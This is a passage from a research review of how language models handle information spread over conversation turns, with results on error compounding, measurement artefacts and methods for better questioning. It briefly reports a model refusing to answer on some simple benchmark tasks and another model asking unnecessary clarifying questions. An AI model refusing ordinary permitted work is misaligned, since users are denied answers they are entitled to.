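Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the simulated user, which never objects to a wrong assumption. The model may take the next message as agreement and keep building on its mistake. When a second model rewrote the conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6% to 54.7%.

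They also argue that the conversation lacks information that no reasoning could recover, which is true at the beginning. By the end, though, the user has normally revealed every fact, and the models in Laban and colleagues' study did well when given those facts in a list. The study's test may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because a real user would often object to a wrong answer. Laban and colleagues, however, expect real conversations to go worse, partly because users may never provide all the facts.

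Another follow-up, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested ten models on factual questions that require combining several pieces of knowledge, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words matched the correct answer. When the models answered from memory, they averaged 23.0 on the original question, 20.5 when they received its pieces as a list, and 19.0 when the pieces arrived over several turns. Spreading the pieces over turns lowered the average by 1.5 points, less than the 2.5 points lost by rewording the question as a list. However, the models knew few of the answers even when given the original question, so their scores had little room to fall.

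When the models could also use retrieved documents, the drop varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7. Even when the searches found every necessary passage in both versions, the models scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, so failure to find the evidence does not explain all of the drop. These drops are smaller than those in Laban and colleagues' study, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for the comparison to show whether newer models have improved.

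Users may also change their minds during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to about 30% when the user's request changed partway through. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the changes became more complex.

Other tests suggest that a long conversation does not by itself hurt performance. In the executable games, models did no worse when a whole previous game was left in the conversation. Agents looking for scaling laws did about as well when they gathered all the data in stages as when they received it at once. These results fit Laban and colleagues' findings if the harm comes mainly from wrong statements about the current problem. A previous game contains no such statements, so the model can safely ignore it. Meaningless text did lower scores in the executable games, but it was mixed with the rules and replies the model had to use.

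The effect may also be weaker in deduction games than in Laban and colleagues' conversations. The models in those conversations were not told that more facts were coming, so an early answer was often reasonable. Under the rules of a deduction game, the player has to ask questions before answering.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing a model each of its own finished games in three forms and asking for one answer to each form. The first would be the full conversation, the second would leave out the model's wrong guesses and comments, and the third would list the facts in one message. If the wrong statements cause the failures, the model should score low only on the full conversation. If the turns themselves cause them, it should also score lower on the second form than on the list.

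### Errors that add up

A long game gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of playing n turns without a mistake is pⁿ. At 97% per turn, the chance of 16 correct turns is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, so a model that seems nearly perfect on single questions would make a mistake in almost two games out of five.

The logic problems by Huang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether each missing fact adds the same risk of error. At high effort, gpt-oss-120B answered every problem correctly when it received the missing facts, so any errors came from having to ask for them. It scored 98.3% with one fact missing. If each missing fact carried the same risk, it would score 0.983³, or 95.0%, with three missing, and it scored 95.3%. Qwen3.5-27B also made no mistakes when it received the facts, but its score fell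 only from 89.8% with one missing to 84.3% with three, compared with the 72.4% predicted by the same calculation. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the difference, because the answers were yes or no.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in a large recent test they often weren't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in groups of four similar versions. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four versions four times.

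The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. If their mistakes had been independent, that average would have been only about 60%.

The difference arises because models tend to fail on the same prompts every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering a prompt correctly on one attempt and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly on all four attempts. If its mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been 91.5%. Most of its failures therefore came from a few prompts that it always got wrong. Across all 18 models, consistent failures caused about half of the shortfall, and the other half came from prompts that a model sometimes got right.

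The same could happen in games. Suppose a model plays 100 games of 16 turns each, making no mistakes in 97 games and a mistake on every turn in the other three. It is right on 97% of its turns, so the simple calculation predicts that it will play 61% of its games without a mistake, but it actually plays 97% of them without one.

*Humanity's First Exam* does not show how mistakes affect the rest of a game, because each attempt is a separate conversation with one question. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that at least one model had failed. Errors of visual perception caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers, but most deduction games use only text.

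The simple calculation also treats every mistake as fatal, although a player can often recover. If a player repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of finishing without a lasting one is:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

For 16 turns at 97% reliability each, this gives a 61% chance of success if the player never repairs a mistake, 79% if it repairs half of them, and 95% if it repairs nine out of ten. Mistakes near the end are harder to repair, so the real chance would be somewhat lower.

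How much errors accumulate depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. A poor first question usually did little lasting harm in the problems by Huang and colleagues. Wrong conclusions were harder to correct in the Turing Machine games, where 53% to 93% of the models' first wrong conclusions about a verifier persisted. If a player drew a wrong conclusion on 3% of its turns, and those conclusions persisted at the same rates, it would finish 64% to 77% of 16-turn games without a lasting wrong conclusion.

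Errors can also add up in complete puzzles, since these can involve many steps. A model reading a finished Mastermind game has to combine several scores and can go wrong on any of them, but it can recheck its work before it answers. A model playing the game has to commit to a guess every turn and can't take it back. Compounding errors explain the gap between complete and interactive puzzles only if the interactive form adds steps or makes mistakes harder to repair.

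One way to test whether errors in updating add up is to correct the model's list of candidates after every turn. The city-guessing game by Pedrozo and colleagues came close to this test, and models won far more often when they could see which cities were still possible. But the list also told them which 40 cities were in the game. In a fairer test, every player would see the full list at the start, and the software would update it for only half of them. If errors add up, the players without updates should fall further behind as the games get longer.

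### Tests that create or hide a gap

Interactive tests can also go wrong in more ways than single-shot ones. The model has to send many messages in the right format, and another model often plays the user or judges the replies. Format errors were common in the executable games, where one badly formatted message ended the game.

The fourth column below shows how often each model won when it did not make a format error, assuming that the published error counts cover all 2,370 tasks:

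| Model | Format errors | Success, all games | Success, no format error | Success with every reply supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 316 | 74.2% | 85.6% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 195 | 45.5% | 49.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-max | 171 | 43.7% | 47.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 49.2% | 51.8% | 54.8% |

Qwen3-max seems to do worse when it has to ask, but the difference disappears without the format errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage from asking grows from about 3 points to 15. Only GPT-5.4 still does worse when it has to ask. This correction is rough because the games with format errors may have been harder than average, and models may also have formatted some answers badly when they had every reply. Agents do need to follow a format, but a misplaced tag is weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

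Mistakes by a simulated user or a judge matter more in long games. If 2% of replies are wrong, independently of one another, 28% of games with 16 replies contain at least one wrong reply. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their conversations by hand and found mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring system in under 5% of them. The mistakes put the model at a disadvantage in under 2% of the conversations, far too few to explain a 39% drop. Handa and Azad had a language model judge whether answers were correct in meaning, and the drop remained.

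Models can also fail without giving a wrong answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit on 2.0% of attempts, but these were spread over 14.7% of the task groups. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score for 16 correct answers from 67.4% to 63.0%. If one such failure ends an interactive game, a low failure rate per turn would similarly affect a larger share of games, even if the model's reasoning was sound.

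Unequal attempts can hide a gap. In Mastermind, GPT-4o won more of its own games than it solved finished ones, because it could keep guessing. Guessable answers also make the gap look smaller. Suppose a model works out a share a of the answers when it has all the facts and a smaller share b when it has to ask. If it guesses the rest and each guess has a chance g of being right, its scores are a + (1 − a)g and b + (1 − b)g. The measured gap is:

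(a − b)(1 − g)

With yes-or-no answers, g is one half, so a real gap of 40 points appears as only 20.

A fair comparison would give the model one scored answer in each form, let it resend badly formatted messages, and use questions with many possible answers. A program would check the answers, and a program or a reliable person would supply the replies in the interactive form. If the gap disappeared under these conditions, measurement would be its main cause.

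The planning tasks by Tang and colleagues already meet some of these conditions, and a model is unlikely to guess a good plan. GPT-6.1 Sol still did much worse on these tasks when it had to ask for the facts. It did somewhat worse even on the easy ones, where it could ask more questions than it needed.

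## What makes models better at gathering information?

Two approaches have produced large gains. In one, an ordinary program tracks the possibilities, so the model doesn't have to update them itself. In the other, the model plays many games during training and receives a reward based on the result. Simpler remedies, such as better instructions, did little when researchers tried them in 2025. Most methods improve one or two of the three skills (asking, updating and stopping) and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Nearly all the results come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

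### Remedies that failed

Zhou and colleagues tried several remedies with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on AR-Bench, their set of detective cases, situation puzzles and number games. Detailed human-written instructions made little difference in the situation puzzles and number games, and worsened results in the detective cases.

Tree search, in which the model proposes several questions at each turn and a component called a verifier picks the most promising one, didn't help reliably either. It works only if some of the proposed questions are good and the verifier picks them. Search helped most in the number game, where a program can judge guesses reliably. In the other two games, the verifier relied on rough signs, such as whether a question revealed a motive or drew a "yes". These are poor guides, because a "no" can rule out just as much. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower on the situation puzzles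 with search (52%) than without it.

The researchers also tried to teach the models by example. They had Llama-3.1-8B play the games with tree search, and labelled a question as good if it raised the progress score and bad if it didn't. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the good questions, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to prefer them to the bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the score in the number game to zero. Direct preference optimisation gave worse results than no training in both the number game and the situation puzzles.

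The examples came from a weak player, which probably limited how much a model could learn from them. The value of a guess also depends on which numbers are still possible, so copying a guess that helped in an earlier game is of little use in the next.

Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method from 2024, is closer to the theory. It simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible question, then picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on Llama-3.1-8B, where it did worse than plain prompting. They attribute this to its need for a list of possible answers that replies can eliminate. The number game has 5,040 possible answers, and a situation puzzle has no such list. A detective case has only five suspects, but a single reply rarely clears one of them. Since the method also depends on the model's own simulations, this result is weak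 evidence of how it would work with a stronger model.

### Letting a program keep the belief

In *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026), the model starts by listing a few unknown features of the situation and the values each could take, so it doesn't need a list of answers. It does this before the conversation begins. If a patient complains of headaches, one feature might be whether they are acute, chronic or episodic. Each combination of values is a possible state, so five features with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 states.

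The model labels each possible value of a feature as likely, neutral or unlikely, and a program turns the labels into probabilities. If the labels count as 4, 2 and 1, for example, a feature with one likely, one neutral and one unlikely value gets probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. The program treats the features as independent and multiplies the probabilities of their values to get the probability of each state. The model then writes a set of questions with possible replies, and uses the same three labels to rate how likely each reply is for each value.

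From then on, the program calculates the expected information gain of every remaining question and selects the one with the highest gain. The user answers in their own words, the model rates how well the answer matches each of the listed replies, and the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Sometimes the remaining questions can't settle the matter in time. The program then asks the model for a new feature and new questions about it. It does this when

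Δ > λ × I × (turns left)

Here Δ is the uncertainty it must still remove before it can answer, I is the expected gain of the best remaining question, and λ controls how readily it adds features. Suppose it must remove 3 bits, the best question gains 0.2 bits, and ten turns are left. Ten such questions would remove only 2 bits, so with λ set to 1 it adds a feature.

This rule responds only to uncertainty, so if the program has become confident of a wrong state, Δ is zero and it adds nothing. The program may also stop, because its stopping rule uses the same probabilities. With a fixed set of answers, it stops once one of them reaches a high enough probability, such as 90%. For open-ended puzzles, it stops once enough features are settled. The model then writes the final answer, using the conversation and the most probable state.

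With Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR outscored the best rival method by a relative 14.6% on the detective cases, 38.5% on the situation puzzles and 30.5% on iCraft-MD, a set of 140 multiple-choice medical cases. It answered 73.6% of the medical cases correctly, compared with roughly 56% for the best rival and 83.6% for a model that received all the patient's information.

Those scores use the settings that performed best on the test problems themselves. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose BALAR's settings on one half of the problems and tested it on the other, it still led in four of six comparisons, even though the rival methods kept their best settings. BALAR needs a fairly capable model, and with Llama-3.1-8B it did not lead on the situation puzzles.

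To see which parts matter, the researchers changed one at a time on the medical cases, with a limit of ten questions:

| Version | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Program chooses the question | 67.9% |
| Model chooses from the same questions | 61.4% |
| Program never adds features | 58.6% |
| Random choice of question | 52.1% |

Choosing well is clearly better than choosing at random. The program's advantage over the model's own choice is less certain, because a gap of 6.5 points on 140 cases could be due to chance.

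The method takes no more turns than competing methods, but it makes many more calls to the model. With five features and ten questions, the published procedure needs 57 calls before the user sees the first question, 50 of them to estimate the replies. With five suspects to question, estimating the replies takes 250 calls. The calls can run at the same time, which shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

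### Filtering the model's guesses

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used a similar method for Twenty Questions, but with whole answers as the candidates. The model suggests people or things that the answer might be, then checks each suggestion against every earlier reply. The program discards those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. The model proposes several questions and estimates the chance of each reply for every candidate, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

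gain = H(average reply) − average H(reply for each candidate)

The first term is high if the player can't predict the reply. The second is high if the reply would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the answer. Suppose the candidates are celebrities. In the researchers' illustration, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because it divides the candidates and has a clear answer for most of them. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The reply is uncertain, but the player would learn almost nothing from it about who the person is.

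Across six models and three sets of 100 hidden answers, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over ordinary prompting. The results for GPT-4o include versions that lack one part of the method:

| Method, with GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
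| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Without the filter | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model picks the question itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Removing the filter lowers performance most on animals and things, where the success rate falls below that of ordinary prompting. GPT-4o often suggested candidates that contradicted earlier replies and became overconfident in a few of them. A question that divides the wrong candidates well is of little use, so the method has to correct how the model updates its candidates before it can improve the model's questions.

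The player never sees a list of possible answers, but the model must still be able to think of the right one. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B reached only 26% on things, up from 10%. The method also improved film recommendations, where each candidate was a paragraph describing a person's taste.

In Battleship, a program can generate complete boards that fit everything the player knows, without relying on the model to suggest them. Grand and colleagues used this kind of calculation to choose among Llama-4-Scout's questions, which made the questions much more informative but hardly improved its shooting. The model would probably gain much more if the calculation also guided its shots, since a program that always shot at the square most likely to contain a ship did far better.

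### A deduction table for Clue

In the Clue games described earlier, only four of 18 ended with a correct accusation. The game has six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms, so there are 324 possible solutions. Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026), in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, gave the same kinds of player a table like the one people fill in on paper. The table records whether each card is, isn't or may be in each player's hand or in the envelope that holds the solution.

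A program fills in the table after every turn. A player who can't disprove a suggestion holds none of its three cards. A player who shows a card that the table's owner can't see holds at least one of the three, and if later replies rule out two of them, that player must hold the third. When only one suspect, one weapon and one room could still be in the envelope, the table shows the solution.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played six games without tables, six in which all six players had one, and six in which two players did. Without tables, players correctly named an average of 0.81 of the three solution cards, and none named all three. With tables, the average was 2.94, and 34 of the 36 accusations were completely right.

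The players with tables had usually seen fewer cards than the players without them, because their games ended within 11 rounds. The players without tables went on to see almost every card and still got the solution wrong, so their weakness was in updating on the evidence. But once the table shows the solution, the player only has to copy it, so the high score with tables mostly reflects the program's deductions. GPT-4o-mini still made 1.67 wrong deductions per game with the table, down from 2.39, while Gemini's rate fell from 2.39 to 0.11.

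Players with the table still kept making suggestions after they had nothing left to learn. In the games where every player had a table, the accusation that ended the game came on average 8 turns (Gemini) or 11 turns (GPT-4o-mini) after a player's table had shown the solution, which is between one and two full rounds. The simplest remedy would be for the program to make the accusation.

In the mixed games, even players without tables did well, naming 2.71 cards correctly on average. Ansell and Toney-Wails propose that the players with tables made more informative suggestions, which helped everyone. Play also continued after the first correct accusation, so some players may have copied it if they could see it.

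### Cutting off games that have gone wrong

A program that tracks the model's beliefs has to run every time the model plays. Training takes a lot of effort at the start, but afterwards the model can play without help. Zhou and colleagues had suggested rewarding a model only for solving the puzzle, not for each question. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, and argue that models learn the wrong lesson from long failed games.

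They measure how far a belief is from the truth by

Ψ = log(1/b)

where b is the probability that the model gives to the true answer. If b is 1, Ψ is zero. Suppose four codes are left in a Mastermind game. A careful player gives the true code a probability of 1/4, so Ψ is 2 bits. A model that has misread a score might give it 1/64, so its Ψ is 6 bits. The error in a single update is how much further from the truth it leaves the model, on average, than Bayes' rule would have done.

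Zou and colleagues assume that beyond some point, update errors grow at least in proportion to Ψ. If so, the errors eventually outweigh anything the model can learn from another reply. They call this the belief-trap region. Once a model enters it, further turns no longer bring its belief closer to the truth on average.

They checked the assumption on one task with Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, and the errors did grow with the distance. But models can recover from a wrong belief. In the Turing Machine games by Zhang and colleagues, o4-mini-high dropped or corrected nearly half of its first wrong conclusions.

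The trap also distorts training. Suppose two good questions raise a model's chance of winning from 10% to 40%, but the model then misreads a reply, asks ten useless questions and loses. The usual methods credit an early question with what happens after it, so the first question gets the final result minus the starting chance, 0 − 10 = −10 points, and training discourages it even though it was a good question. If the game had ended when the model got stuck, the same question would have earned 40 − 10 = +30 points. This problem is more likely the longer the model keeps asking useless questions.

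The remedy, called T3, cuts off a training game once the model seems stuck. Researchers can't observe the model's belief directly, so they use a different sign of being stuck for each task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with three standard algorithms (PPO, GRPO and GSPO). In each pair below, the first score is from ordinary training and the second is from training with T3. The scores are percentages, except for the situation puzzles, where they measure word overlap with the official explanation from 0 to 100.

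| Task | Game ends early if | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a hidden number | a guess contradicts earlier scores | 20.9 | 91.6 / 94.0 | 61.3 / 91.4 | 96.1 / 99.7 |
| Identify logic circuits | three turns exclude no candidate | 12.5 | 61.7 / 77.8 | 79.3 / 81.3 | 77.7 / 81.0 |
| Situation puzzles | five replies in a row are "unknown" | 19.5 | 28.8 / 36.9 | 36.5 / 39.5 | 36.6 / 37.0 |
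| Estimate film preferences | the estimate gets worse twice in a row | 23.7 | 42.0 / 49.0 | 51.7 / 52.3 | 59.0 / 62.0 |
| Recommend a new film | the estimate gets worse twice in a row | 27.7 | 24.3 / 38.0 | 12.0 / 32.7 | 14.7 / 55.7 |

On the first four tasks, ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement, and T3 usually adds a few points. On film recommendation, ordinary training left the model worse than before with all three algorithms, but adding T3 made it better than before each time. After training, the small model found the hidden number more often than o3-mini (99.7% against 95.3%), although o3-mini was still better at circuits and film recommendations.

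Some of T3's benefit comes simply from shortening games. When circuit games had a 10% chance of ending at random on each turn, PPO's score rose from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half the gain from T3. With a 50% chance, the score fell to 13.2%.

T3 adds no calls when the model plays, and it cut training tokens by up to 34%. It doesn't strictly need a list of candidates either, since the sign for the situation puzzles is a run of useless replies. But someone has to find a good sign for each task, and the one for film preferences uses the true preferences during training.

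The tests outside the training range used harder versions of the same tasks. A 14B model trained with T3 to pick circuits from a pool of ten scored 86.3% on pools of that size and 35.7% on pools of thirty. Most of the skill did not carry over to the larger pools, though the model still did better there than one given ordinary training, which scored 31.5%.

### Teaching a model to ask as a program would

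Training can also reward the questions themselves. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Twenty Questions. They rewarded a question for its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM, and for leading to a correct guess within three turns. The models hardly ever guessed at first, so the researchers started training with the reward for correct guesses and added the reward for information gain later. Rewarding only informative questions might have produced a model that never guesses.

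The training more than doubled the success rate of the 7B model, but the 14B model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run as BED-LLM and beat it in two of four comparisons. In one comparison, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained model, which never happened in the tests by Choudhury and colleagues. The benefit of the outside program may therefore depend on the model and the set-up.

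Hartmann and colleagues also found that the 7B model gathered information better on MediQ, the medical benchmark, although its training had included no medical questions. This improvement is better evidence of a general skill than improvement on a harder version of the same game would be.

BALAR can act as a teacher too. Echarghaoui and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of BALAR's medical consultations, then tested it on other patients from the same set. Before training, the small model typically asked only two or three different questions in 25 turns and otherwise repeated itself. The table shows how often the final diagnosis was right, depending on which model made it from the record:

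| Training | Diagnosis by Qwen2.5-32B | Diagnosis by the small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5% | 52.9% |
| Imitating BALAR | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Preferring more informative questions | 74.8% | 62.9% |
| Reward for reducing uncertainty | 75.6% | 63.9% |

The small model learned to ask better questions, but the larger model still made much better use of the replies. Imitation worked here, although it had failed on AR-Bench. One likely reason is that BALAR was a better teacher than Llama-3.1-8B with tree search. The examples also included a summary of BALAR's belief at each turn, so the student could learn why a question was useful.

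### Learning to ask before answering

A model that answers too early needs to notice that information is missing. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed Proactive Interactive Reasoning, a method that trains a model to interrupt its reasoning with a question. They started with records of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found the steps where it was least certain, judged by the probabilities of the words it chose. They had GPT-4o-mini insert a question and a reply at those points, then trained a 7B reasoning model on the edited records.

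Next, the model practised with a simulated user. It earned a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus if its questions were helpful and few. The bonus was proportional to (5 − n)/4, where n was the number of questions and five was the limit, so the model got the full bonus with one question, half with three and none with five.

The first stage alone didn't help. On mathematics problems with vague requests, the model's accuracy fell from 15.2% to 9.7% when it could ask questions, then rose to 32.7% after practice with the simulated user. The best competing method reached 22.9%. Both parts of the bonus mattered, because rewarding only helpfulness led to more questions and rewarding only brevity reduced accuracy to 25.1%.

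To isolate the value of asking, we can compare the trained model with a version that practised without a user:

| Task | Without a user | With a user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 20.8 | 32.7 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 10.9 | 22.9 |
| Document editing (similarity to the target) | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Asking questions added about 12 points in mathematics and programming, but almost nothing in document editing. So the 13.4-point lead over other methods in document editing must come from something else, such as the underlying model or the rest of the training.

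Chen and colleagues report that the skill carries over to other tasks, but some of this evidence is weak. After training on mathematics, the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 19.8% to 45.5% when GPT-4o-mini played the user. With a weaker simulated user, it reached only 25.6%. GPT-4o-mini can answer 81.4% of these questions alone, so it may simply have given the model hints.

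A test that mixes clear and ambiguous questions is more informative. The trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked unnecessarily on 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. Training made it more likely to ask in general, but only somewhat better at telling when it should. Real people preferred it to an ordinary reasoning model on problems with missing facts, by 52% to 20%, although the eight participants were members of the research group.

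Qiu and colleagues address a narrower problem by training models to pause and say when information is insufficient. Each turn of delay halves the reward for noticing, and pausing on a complete problem is penalized. With this training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B detected 86% of the incomplete problems in a mixed test, up from 42%, and 96% of its warnings were justified. Its score on complete school mathematics problems also rose from 52.0% to 69.7%.

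Practice through reinforcement learning again worked better than imitation, bringing the model's success rate on incomplete problems to 61.6%, compared with 31.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The improvement carried over to questions about common sense and to questions that require combining several facts. Success also rose from 12.8% to 47.2% when replies were full of irrelevant chat. None of these tests required the model to decide which fact to request, so they don't show that it would ask better questions in a deduction game.

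### Would these methods help current models?

Some of the weaknesses may shrink without special training. On one of the two sets of incomplete mathematics problems, the newer Qwen3-1.7B solved 62.0% before training. A warning that facts might be missing raised this to 64.2%, and training to 65.8%. But stronger models don't always gain less from methods that improve information gathering. BED-LLM improved GPT-4o by 30 to 48 points, compared with 16 to 55 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. T3 helped the 7B and 14B models more than a 3B one.

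Among current models, the clearest gain from a change in method came from preserving GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning between turns on ARC-AGI-3. Like the Clue table, this saves the model from reconstructing what it has learned, but here the model still does all the deduction itself.

Preserved reasoning can't supply facts the model never asked for, and failing to ask is the main problem in the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues. A program like BALAR might help there, because the model's records already list the vehicles, staff and other objects that could have changed. The program could treat each doubtful record as an unknown feature and ask first about those most likely to alter the plan. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-6.1 Sol the same tasks with and without such a program, allowing the same number of questions, and scoring only the first plan.
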